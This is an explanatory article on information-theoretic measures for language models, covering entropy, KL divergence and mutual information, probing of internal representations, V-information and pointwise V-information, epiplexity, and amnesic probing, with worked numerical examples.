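# KL Divergence and Mutual Information in Language Models: Diagnostic Measures and Decision Filters

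## Entropy, divergence and mutual information, and two ways of using them

Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) and mutual information are quantities from information theory, the mathematics Shannon (1948) developed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* for sending messages over telegraph and telephone lines. KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Both apply directly to language models, because a language model is a probability distribution over text. Researchers use them to describe what these models have learned. They also use them to decide which passages to give a model, whether the model should answer at all, and how far further training may move it from its starting point.

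### From next tokens to whole strings

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After any run of tokens it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and those probabilities sum to 1. One entry in the vocabulary is an end symbol (EOS). Multiplying the probabilities along a string $x = x_1 \dots x_n$, with the end symbol last, gives the probability of the whole string:

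$$p(x) = p(\mathrm{EOS} \mid x)\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})$$

Shannon treated written English as a source that produces symbols one after another, with probabilities that depend on the earlier symbols. To make samples by hand that imitated English two letters at a time, he opened a book at random and noted a letter, turned to another page, read until that letter came up again, and noted the letter after it. The same method with words produced runs like "attack on an English writer that the character of this". He stopped there because the next stage would have taken an enormous amount of work.

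The string probabilities do not automatically sum to 1. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) give a small model over two symbols, *a* and *b*, in which *b* can only be followed by another *b*. Each next-symbol distribution sums to 1, yet the finite strings have a total probability of only 1/3. The rest belongs to strings that never end. The paper also proves that this cannot happen with transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. So the formulas below hold for a single next token, a short answer or a whole document.

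### Surprisal, entropy and cross-entropy

The surprisal of an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, $-\log p(x)$. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and 1 nat is about 1.443 bits. Machine learning papers mostly use nats, often without stating the unit.

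Logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprisal of a string is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. In bits, this sum is the length to which an ideal compression program could shrink the text using the model's probabilities, so better prediction means a smaller file. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) use this relationship in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*.

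Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution's own outcomes:

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$$

Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, and it reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ outcomes are equally likely. Suppose a model has to choose between answers A, B and C. Its probabilities are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) without a supporting passage and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) with one in the prompt. The passage makes the model more certain, and the entropy falls from 0.950 to 0.639 nats, against a maximum of 1.099 for three options. But entropy doesn't depend on which answer is most probable, so (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), where B is the most probable, also has an entropy of 0.639 nats.

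Cross-entropy brings in a second distribution. It is the average surprisal under $Q$ of outcomes that actually come from $P$:

$$H(P,Q) = -\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x)$$

If the answers follow the with-passage distribution and someone scores them with the without-passage probabilities, the average surprisal is 1.500 nats.

### KL divergence and its direction

Of those 1.500 nats, 0.639 would remain even for someone who used the right distribution. The other 0.861 is the price of using the wrong one, and that is the KL divergence:

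$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = H(P,Q) - H(P) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Kullback and Leibler introduced it for the problem of telling statistical populations apart, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*. It also goes by the name relative entropy. $Q$ is the reference distribution, and swapping it with $P$ generally changes the result, as the terms of the example make plain (in nats):

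| Answer | Without passage | With passage | Term in KL(with ‖ without) | Term in KL(without ‖ with) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1090 | −0.2773 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1792 | 1.0751 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.8605 | 0.9364 |

KL from the new distribution to the old is 0.861 nats, and nearly all of it comes from A, the answer that the passage promoted. KL in the other direction is 0.936 nats, and the large term comes from B, the answer that the passage displaced. KL weights each log-ratio by the answer's probability under the first distribution, so the first value mainly reflects the answers the model now favors, and the second mainly reflects those it favored before. A reported KL value is therefore incomplete without the order of the distributions.

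The two numbers are close here, but they can be far apart. If the with-passage distribution were (0.8, 0.2, 0), so that C was impossible, KL from new to old would be 0.889 nats. KL from old to new would be infinite, because the old distribution produces C a fifth of the time and an outcome with probability zero has infinite surprisal. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, illustrate this with a fair coin and a trick coin that always lands heads. After seven heads in a row, an observer will suspect the trick coin but can never be sure, whereas a single tail proves the coin is fair. KL from the trick coin to the fair one is 1 bit, and KL from the fair coin to the trick one is infinite.

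A language model rarely assigns a token a probability of exactly zero, because the usual final step of its computation gives every token a positive probability. Zeros usually come from later processing. Sampling only from the fifty most likely tokens sets the probability of all the others to zero, and estimating a distribution by counting twenty sampled answers gives a probability of zero to any answer that did not appear.

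Total variation distance avoids both complications. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_E |P(E)-Q(E)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Total variation distance is symmetric, has no unit and never exceeds 1. In the original example it is 0.6, which is the difference between the two probabilities of the event "the answer is A". Pinsker's inequality states that $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ with KL in nats, so a KL of 0.861 nats allows a total variation distance of at most 0.656. A small KL therefore guarantees a small total variation distance. A small total variation distance does not guarantee a small KL, because a single outcome with probability 0.001 under $P$ and zero under $Q$ makes KL infinite.

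The right quantity to report depends on the question. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) compares the short word sequences in a body of text with those generated by a simple short-memory model fitted to the same text. It relies on KL and the sum of absolute differences (twice the total variation distance), and treats entropy as secondary. Entropy measures how varied the text is, which doesn't show whether the fitted model could have produced it.

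### What the training loss contains

Rearranging the definition of KL gives an identity:

$$H(P,Q) = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q)$$

Polyanskiy and Wu prove that KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It follows that, of all possible $Q$, the one with the lowest cross-entropy is $P$ itself. Language models train on exactly this quantity. $P$ is the distribution of the text that people write, $Q$ is the model, and lowering the average surprisal of real text brings the model closer to $P$. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the identity for next-token prediction, with $X$ for the context and $Y$ for what follows:

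$$\text{loss} = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{Y\mid X} \parallel Q_{Y\mid X})\big]$$

The first term is a property of the text. Many words can reasonably follow "she opened the", and no model, however large, can remove that uncertainty without more context. The second term is the extra loss caused by errors in the model's predicted probabilities.

The loss measured in training is the sum of entropy and KL, and it doesn't show how much each contributes. A loss of 2 nats per token could be almost all entropy or could include a good deal of KL. The two can't be separated for a single word from the loss alone. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), which calls the KL part excess entropy, notes that one would have to ask humans. Comparing many models gives an indirect estimate. As models grow, their loss tends to fall along a smooth curve towards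 a constant, and *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets the constant as the entropy of the data and the shrinking remainder as KL. This interpretation assumes that with unlimited data, size and computing power the model would match the true distribution exactly. If a type of model could never learn some regularity, the constant would include KL as well.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, because $H(P)$ is the same for two models evaluated on the same text. The difference between their expected losses therefore equals the difference between their KL divergences, even though neither divergence is known. If the models have different vocabularies, their losses must be compared per text rather than per token.

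### Mutual information

Two variables are independent when their joint distribution equals the product of their separate (marginal) distributions. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the two:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathrm{KL}(P_{XY} \parallel P_X P_Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}$$

Mutual information also equals $H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, the uncertainty about $Y$ minus the average uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric, so $X$ gives as much information about $Y$ as $Y$ gives about $X$.

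Suppose a binary variable and a cue are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they agree 90% of the time. The variable's entropy is 1 bit before the cue is seen and 0.469 bits afterwards, when the odds are 90 to 10. The mutual information is therefore 0.531 bits, so the cue supplies only a little more than half of the information. The joint distribution gives the same number, with a probability of 0.45 for each agreeing pair and 0.05 for each disagreeing pair, compared with 0.25 for every pair under independence.

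The term inside the average is the pointwise mutual information of one particular pair:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(x;y) = \log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)} = \log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}$$

This is 0.848 bits when the cue agrees and −2.322 bits when it disagrees. The second figure is negative because the cue has made the true value look less likely than before. Mutual information can never be negative, but its individual terms can, so anyone who uses it on single cases has to allow for negative values.

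Mutual information is also the average, over values of $X$, of the KL divergence from the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ to the overall distribution of $Y$. The passage example has approximately this form, with the passage as $X$ and the answer as $Y$. The match isn't exact because a model's distribution of answers without a passage may differ from the average of its distributions over all the passages it might have seen, and the formula uses that average.

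Processing cannot add to any of this. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only by way of $Y$, the data processing inequality states that

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

If a second step flips the 90% cue 10% of the time, the result agrees with the original variable 82% of the time, and the mutual information drops from 0.531 to 0.320 bits. Likewise, applying the same operation to two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them. In the earlier example, merging answers B and C into "not A" lowers the divergence from 0.861 to 0.832 nats.

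A language model computes its internal states from the text, so those states cannot hold more information about, for example, the grammar of a sentence than the sentence itself does. Yet the grammar may be much easier to extract from the states. Mutual information does not reflect that difference. Usable information is meant to capture it by counting only what a stated family of predictors can extract.

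### Describing a model and deciding with a measure

Diagnostic use means reporting a measure, usually an average, to describe or explain how a model behaves. In a typical example, Li and colleagues had 14 language models from 2023 compress text and other data from 83 successive months between 2017 and 2023, and tracked how the compression changed over time. On Wikipedia articles and BBC news, two generations of Meta's models, LLaMA and Llama-2, did about equally well up to 2020, roughly where LLaMA's training data end. After that, LLaMA compressed new text markedly worse, while Llama-2's performance on the news articles stayed steady until its own cutoff in September 2022. The averages describe how the models perform as the text gets newer. No article is treated differently because of its score, and a few unusual articles barely affect the result.

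An operational filter is a rule that compares a measure with a threshold, case by case, and acts on the result. The phrase comes from *Entropic Context Shaping* (Kim, 2026), which presents KL divergence "as an operational filter rather than a diagnostic tool". The paper considers an assistant that has to choose which parts of a long conversation history to put in the prompt. One version of the rule computes how much each candidate passage raises the log-probability of the correct answer, and keeps the passage only if the rise exceeds a threshold. If A is correct in the worked example, the rise is $\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.2 = 1.386$ nats, so a threshold of 1 keeps the passage and a threshold of 1.5 discards it. Because each score determines whether a passage is kept, a decision rule must meet conditions that a reported average need not.

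Training losses are a third use, and the largest by volume, since every language model that learns by next-token prediction does so by minimising a cross-entropy. KL itself serves as a loss in distillation, where a student model learns to reproduce the output distribution of a teacher model. The direction of the KL matters here too. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) analyses training on KL from teacher to student, for students that can sharpen or flatten their predictions separately in each context. When this training converges, the student's entropy equals the teacher's entropy plus the remaining KL between them, so a student that cannot copy its teacher perfectly ends up less certain than the teacher.

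## Measuring what a model's internal states hold

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer recomputes that vector using the surrounding tokens. These vectors are the model's internal states, or representations. To find out what they contain, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the text from a vector, such as a word's grammatical role. In "love is blind", *love* is the subject, and in "greed can blind love" it is the direct object. If a probe can tell these roles apart using only the vector for *love*, that vector must contain information about the rest of the sentence. Much of the early work was on BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learned by filling in missing words.

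### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Call the property $T$ and the representation $R$. Probing papers mostly report accuracy. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the quantity researchers are really after is the mutual information between the two:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Counting labels gives a good estimate of the first term. The second needs the true probability $p(t \mid r)$ of each label given each vector, which nobody has. What a researcher does have is the probe's probability $q(t \mid r)$, and from it the probe's average surprisal at the correct labels. Multiplying and dividing by $p$ inside the logarithm splits that average in two:

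$$H_q(T \mid R) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(t \mid r)\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \frac{p(t \mid r)}{q(t \mid r)}\Big] = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot \mid r) \parallel q(\cdot \mid r))\big]$$

This is the identity for the training loss again, with the probe in place of the language model. KL is never negative, so the probe's cross-entropy overstates $H(T \mid R)$, and

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

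Pimentel and colleagues measured 3.61 bits for the entropy $H(T)$ of English part-of-speech tags and 0.23 bits for the cross-entropy of a probe on BERT's vectors. The vectors therefore hold at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits. A better probe has a smaller KL term, which raises this lower bound, and apart from sampling error the bound cannot exceed the true mutual information. Researchers should therefore use the best probe available, however large. The usual advice had been to keep the probe simple so that it would read the representation rather than learn the task by itself.

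### What a perfect probe would measure

Pimentel and colleagues then drew an awkward conclusion from their own definition, using two premises. The first is that BERT computes the same vectors every time it receives the same sentence $S$, so by the data processing inequality those vectors cannot hold more information about $T$ than $S$ does.

The other premise is that every word in every sentence gets a vector of its own. The paper defends this as a mild assumption, since there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many points in a space of real-valued vectors, so an exact collision would be a freak event. If no two vectors coincide, some function maps the vectors back to the sentence. Applying the data processing inequality to that inverse function shows that the sentence cannot hold more information about $T$ than the vectors do. The two inequalities together give

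$$I(T;R) = I(T;S)$$

A perfect probe, one with a KL term of zero, would thus measure how much information a sentence carries about its own grammar, which is a property of the language. The result would be the same for any network that represents different sentences differently, including one with random weights, because the proof assumes nothing about training.

One can quibble with the second premise because computers store numbers with finite precision, a limit the paper sets aside. But it is more natural to give up the starting point, because researchers who ask whether BERT's vectors hold syntax probably don't mean to ask whether someone with unlimited data and computing power could recover the sentence and then parse it.

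The paper's experiments ask how much the vectors add to a baseline. A control function $\mathbf{c}$ replaces each vector with one that depends only on the word, whatever the sentence. The gain is $I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R))$, which equals the conditional mutual information $I(T;R \mid \mathbf{c}(R))$. Pimentel and colleagues estimated it for a multilingual BERT in eleven languages, on part-of-speech tags and on dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words. For each estimate they trained 50 probes with randomly drawn settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. The main baseline was fastText, a method that gives each word one fixed vector. Four of the languages show the range of results (uncertainty left about the label, in bits, with the gain as a share of $H(T)$):

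| Language | Part of speech: BERT | fastText | Gain | Dependency label: BERT | fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 4.4% | 0.45 | 1.00 | 12.2% |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.8% | 0.40 | 0.76 | 8.7% |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −3.5% | 1.17 | 1.23 | 1.6% |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −4.2% | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.2% |

BERT gave more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It gave more about dependency labels in all eleven, but the largest gain was only 12%, in English. Gains reached 33.7% over a cruder baseline that only identifies the word. The 12% makes the difference between BERT and fastText look smaller than it is, because it is a share of the label's whole entropy. BERT leaves 0.45 bits of uncertainty about English dependency labels, less than half of the 1.00 bit that fastText leaves.

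The true gains cannot be negative, because BERT's vectors determine the word and so in theory hold at least as much information as fastText's. A negative estimate means that the probe on BERT's vectors had a larger KL term than the probe on fastText's. On parts of speech, the estimates were negative for six of eleven languages, so the probes' errors were about as large as the effect under study.

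### Control tasks and description length

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied by rearranging the same equation:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)\big]$$

A probe can have a low loss because the representation is informative or because the probe fits the true distribution well. On one view, this restores the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that has learned the task. For a single representation, $I(T;R)$ is fixed, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate of it. When two representations are compared, however, both $I(T;R)$ and the probe's fit can differ, so the ranking may reflect the probes rather than the representations, as it evidently did for Turkish parts of speech.

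The distinction between what a representation holds and what a probe learns goes back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). In the paper's control task, each word in the vocabulary has a fixed random label, and the same kind of probe is trained to predict it. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that does well on both can memorise each word's label, so its score on the real task is weak evidence about the representation. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as multilayer ones and more selective. On predicting grammatical dependencies between words, multilayer probes were more accurate, and design changes could make them more selective with a fairly small loss of accuracy.

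Pimentel and colleagues objected that a lookup table solves a control task almost perfectly, so probes score higher on selectivity simply for being bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which probed a model by prompting it, found another problem. Its probe reached 74.48% accuracy on randomly assigned tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot contain random labels. A control label depends only on the word's identity, so a vector that identifies the word also determines the label.

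The same point weakens an equivalence result by Zhu and Rudzicz. They derived nearly identical errors for selectivity and for the gain over a control function, but the derivation assumes that the control label is independent of the representation. They also ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria and reported that the two "highly agree", but the rank correlations were between 0.09 and 0.16, which is close to no agreement. Accuracy-based and cross-entropy-based versions of the same control had a similarly low correlation.

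Control tasks nevertheless remain standard; *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for probes. They seem most useful when they rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would recover the correct answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a successful state above a failed one. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

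*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) uses a different measure, the number of bits a sender must transmit to give a receiver the labels when both already have the vectors. In the online version, the sender transmits a first batch of labels with a uniform code, and both parties train the same probe on that batch. The probe's surprisal at the next batch of labels determines how many bits that batch takes. They retrain the probe after each batch until all the labels have been sent. The total depends on how well the probe finally performs and how many examples it needed to get there.

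Suppose a probe is trained on two representations, each with 100,000 labels, and ends up at 0.2 bits per label on both. It needs 1,000 labels to reach that level on the first and 10,000 on the second, averaging 1.2 bits per label until then. The final scores are identical, but the description lengths are 21,000 and 30,000 bits. Voita and Titov tested the method on a multilayer probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity, and reported that the method didn't need the tuning that selectivity required.

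Pimentel and colleagues ended by urging the field to define ease of extraction. They did not accept probe size as a definition, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function if it is wide enough. They named one theory, which had appeared the same year, that might provide a definition.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with an observer who can use only certain predictors. The set of these predictors is the predictive family $\mathcal{V}$. Each predictor $f$ in it takes either an input $x$ or an empty input $\varnothing$, and outputs a probability distribution over $Y$. The observer's uncertainty is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can achieve, with the input and without it:

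$$H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\big]$$

V-information is the difference:

$$I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X)$$

The family $\mathcal{V}$ must satisfy one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a member can output some distribution, another member must output that distribution for every input. An observer who gains nothing from $X$ can then ignore it, so V-information is never negative, and it is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If it contains linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, V-information is the variance that a linear regression explains.

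For probing, let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of probes that can at least match the overall label frequencies. Then $I_\mathcal{V}(R \to T)$ is the best lower bound on mutual information that the family can give. Pimentel and colleagues had to count the best probe's remaining KL term as estimation error, but under $\mathcal{V}$-information it measures the information about $T$ that the family cannot extract from $R$.

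Encryption is the standard example. If someone encrypts messages with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public, anyone with unlimited computation could recover them. The encrypted text therefore has the same mutual information with, for example, the messages' topic as the plain text does. But decryption creates information that a family of ordinary language-processing models can use, so the V-information for that family rises from close to zero to a substantial amount.

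For a smaller example, let $a$ and $b$ be two fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let $Y$ be 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. The pair determines $Y$, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a fixed curve, can do no better than predict 50–50 every time, so the V-information is 0. If the product $ab$ is added as a third input, the V-information rises to 1 bit, because $Y = a + b - 2ab$ is a weighted sum of the three inputs. The added input supplies a multiplication that no predictor in the family could perform. If the family had already included a version of each predictor that first multiplies the inputs, adding the product would not have increased the V-information.

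Processing data can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, but *Data Checklist* (2024) says it isn't one, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, where it still holds, and it doesn't apply to V-information. V-information is also asymmetric. Some functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert, so an input can be far more informative about the output than the output is about the input.

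V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information in high dimensions, where the known estimators have serious limits. A researcher trains one predictor with the input and one without it, and subtracts their losses on held-out data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error for the version that uses the average losses on a sample of $N$ examples. If all log-probabilities lie between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

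$$\big| I_\mathcal{V} - \hat I_\mathcal{V} \big| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

$\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit noise in a sample of $N$ examples. It typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. With $B = 5$ nats and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term alone is 0.30 nats for 10,000 examples and 0.03 nats for a million, so the guarantee is fairly loose at ordinary sample sizes. It also concerns the best predictor in the family, which training a large neural network may not find.

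The framework also improves on the baseline comparisons in the eleven-language study. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the probe the baseline and the representation together and measures

$$I_\mathcal{V}(R \to T \mid B) = H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid B) - H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid B, R)$$

where $B$ is now the baseline. Subtracting two separate probing scores can give a negative number, as it did for Turkish. Here both probes have the baseline, so the representation gets credit only for what it adds, and a negative value can come only from imperfect training or a small sample.

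### One example at a time

V-information is an average over a dataset. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, defined a version for single examples, pointwise V-information (PVI). They fine-tune a model twice, once on inputs with their labels and once on the labels with an empty input. Call the resulting predictors $g'$ and $g$. For a held-out input $x$ with correct label $y$,

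$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

If the null model $g$ gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 and the model that reads the input gives it 0.9, the PVI is $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits. If the model that reads the input gives it only 0.1, the PVI is $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$ bits, and the model would have done better on this example without the input. These values equal the pointwise mutual information in the 90% cue example, because the predictions there are also the true probabilities. A prediction can be correct even when its PVI is negative. If the correct label is common and the null model gives it 0.7, but the input lowers that to 0.6, the PVI is −0.22 bits and the model still predicts the correct label.

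Ethayarajh and colleagues computed PVI for three datasets. In SNLI and MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In CoLA, it decides whether a sentence is grammatical. With BERT, correctly predicted examples had a higher mean PVI than wrongly predicted ones, by 3.03 bits on SNLI, 2.87 on MultiNLI and 2.45 on CoLA. In all three datasets, predictions started to go wrong at about 0.5 bits. PVI values from different models correlated above 0.80 on SNLI, but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, which has less usable information. A low PVI can therefore depend as much on the model as on the example.

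Some of the lowest PVI values belonged to examples with doubtful labels. "Cynthia chewed", which CoLA lists as ungrammatical, had a PVI of −3.51 bits, although many speakers would accept the sentence. Because a low PVI can indicate a doubtful label, PVI has become a candidate rule for discarding training data. As models overfitted SNLI over ten epochs, V-information, the average PVI, fell well before accuracy did, because the models assigned less probability to correct labels long before they started predicting wrong ones.

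Changing the input shows where the usable information comes from. For SNLI, the mean PVI in bits depended as follows on the correct label and on what BERT received:

| Correct label | Both sentences | Both, words shuffled | Hypothesis only | Premise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.188 | 1.130 | 0.573 | 0.032 |
| Neutral | 1.064 | 0.984 | 0.553 | −0.016 |
| Contradiction | 1.309 | 1.224 | 0.585 | −0.016 |

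In natural language inference, a task meant to test whether one sentence follows from another, shuffling the words hardly changes the amount of usable information about the label. The hypothesis alone provides about half of that information, which it could not do if the label depended only on the relation between the sentences. The people who wrote the hypotheses left clues in their choice of words. In a hate-speech dataset, the posts held 0.724 bits of BERT-usable information about the label, and 0.490 bits remained after the researchers deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words.

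All these numbers depend on the observer, and a study can deliberately measure the information available to a particular one. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) had GPT-5-mini judge product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to predict GPT-5-mini's decisions with and without the listing text. Listings from after ChatGPT's release held 0.143 bits more machine-usable information about those decisions than earlier listings, over 40% of the maximum possible increase. A study with human participants found little or no change in the information people could use. The data are observational, so they don't establish why sellers' texts changed.

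### Charging for the predictor

V-information takes the best predictor in the family and ignores how complicated that predictor is. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, include the complexity in the accounting. Among all programs that can compute probabilities and generate samples within a time limit $T$, they select the one that gives the shortest total description of the data:

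$$P^\ast = \arg\min_{P} \big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \big\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. The length of the optimal program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with this much time can extract. The second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that still looks random to such an observer.

Pseudorandom generators, the programs behind much of cryptography, show how this differs from Shannon's measure. A generator stretches a random seed of $k$ bits into a much longer string of $n$ bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. The Shannon entropy of the string is at most $k$, because the seed determines the whole string. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is nearly $n$, while its epiplexity stays nearly constant. To an observer without the seed, the string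 is almost pure noise with nothing to learn, even though a short, fast program produced it.

A simple way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. This applies the online code from description-length probing to whole datasets. In the invented tagging example, the area is 1,000 bits for the first representation and 10,000 for the second. The larger area is a drawback for someone probing a model, since it shows that the property was hard to extract, but it may appeal to someone choosing training data, because the network had more structure to learn. Finzi and colleagues present the loss-curve estimate as a heuristic and also give a more rigorous estimate, which adds up the KL divergence between a teacher model and a student model during training. They also note that epiplexity doesn't show whether the structure will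 help with any particular task.

### Encoded and used

None of these measures shows that the model uses the information. A probe can read any part of a vector, including parts that later layers don't use. For example, a state might have one component for grammatical number and another for sentence length, with an output that depends only on the first. A probe would recover sentence length perfectly, even though changing that component would have no effect on the output.

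Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property, such as part of speech, from the internal states and compares the model's word predictions before and after. If the predictions get worse, the model was presumably using the property. The main result was that high probing accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

The removal has to be precise, or the drop in performance may just come from general damage to the model. The early method, INLP, trains a linear classifier for the property, deletes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats until no linear classifier works. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with two newer methods that alter the vectors less. In two of three cases, deleting random directions harmed the model more than INLP's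 targeted deletion did, so the effect of INLP was hard to attribute to the property. This did not happen with the newer methods. Restoring the correct value of the property also recovered more performance under the newer methods, which is good evidence that the missing information had caused the drop. But all these methods remove only what a linear probe can find. They bring V-information to zero for linear predictors, while a later nonlinear layer may still have access to the property.

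Finding no effect after removing information is also weak evidence if the removal was incomplete. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction doesn't test whether a model needs a property, because the same information may be present in other directions. Training a new probe after the deletion is one way to check.

There is a theoretical reason to expect language models to make some use of the linguistic information they hold. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) prove that removing information about a linguistic property makes a model's word predictions worse, and that the damage grows with how strongly the property depends on the text. They also deleted increasing shares of the weights of three models. Prediction hardly suffered until about 60% of the weights were gone, after which probing scores mostly fell along with prediction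 quality. The theoretical result is compatible with the amnesic results, because the damage depends on how closely a property is tied to the words, which can differ from how easily a probe can read it. It also makes any removal experiment harder to interpret, since deleting part of speech inevitably deletes some information about which word it was.

Interventions are easiest to interpret when the information can reach the model's output by only one route. In *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models*, Haq (2026) gave GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, a 64-number memory as its only access to earlier turns of a guessing task. The model reached 89.1% accuracy, and zeroing or shuffling the memory reduced this substantially. The experiment is small and has a single author, but its design makes it unlikely that the memory holds the information without the model using it.

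### Information along a chain of reasoning

Recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. To study where in the chain the answer forms, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, measured the mutual information between the internal state at each generated token and the model's representation of the correct answer. They tested six open reasoning models on competition mathematics problems. Mutual information was low and stable at most steps but peaked suddenly at between 0.5% and 4.8% of them, depending on the model. The tokens at these peaks were often "So", "Hmm" or "Wait".

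The lower end of that range is unremarkable, because about 0.35% of values from a normal distribution would count as peaks by chance. The paper defines a peak as a value that exceeds the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. The upper end of the range is well above 0.35%.

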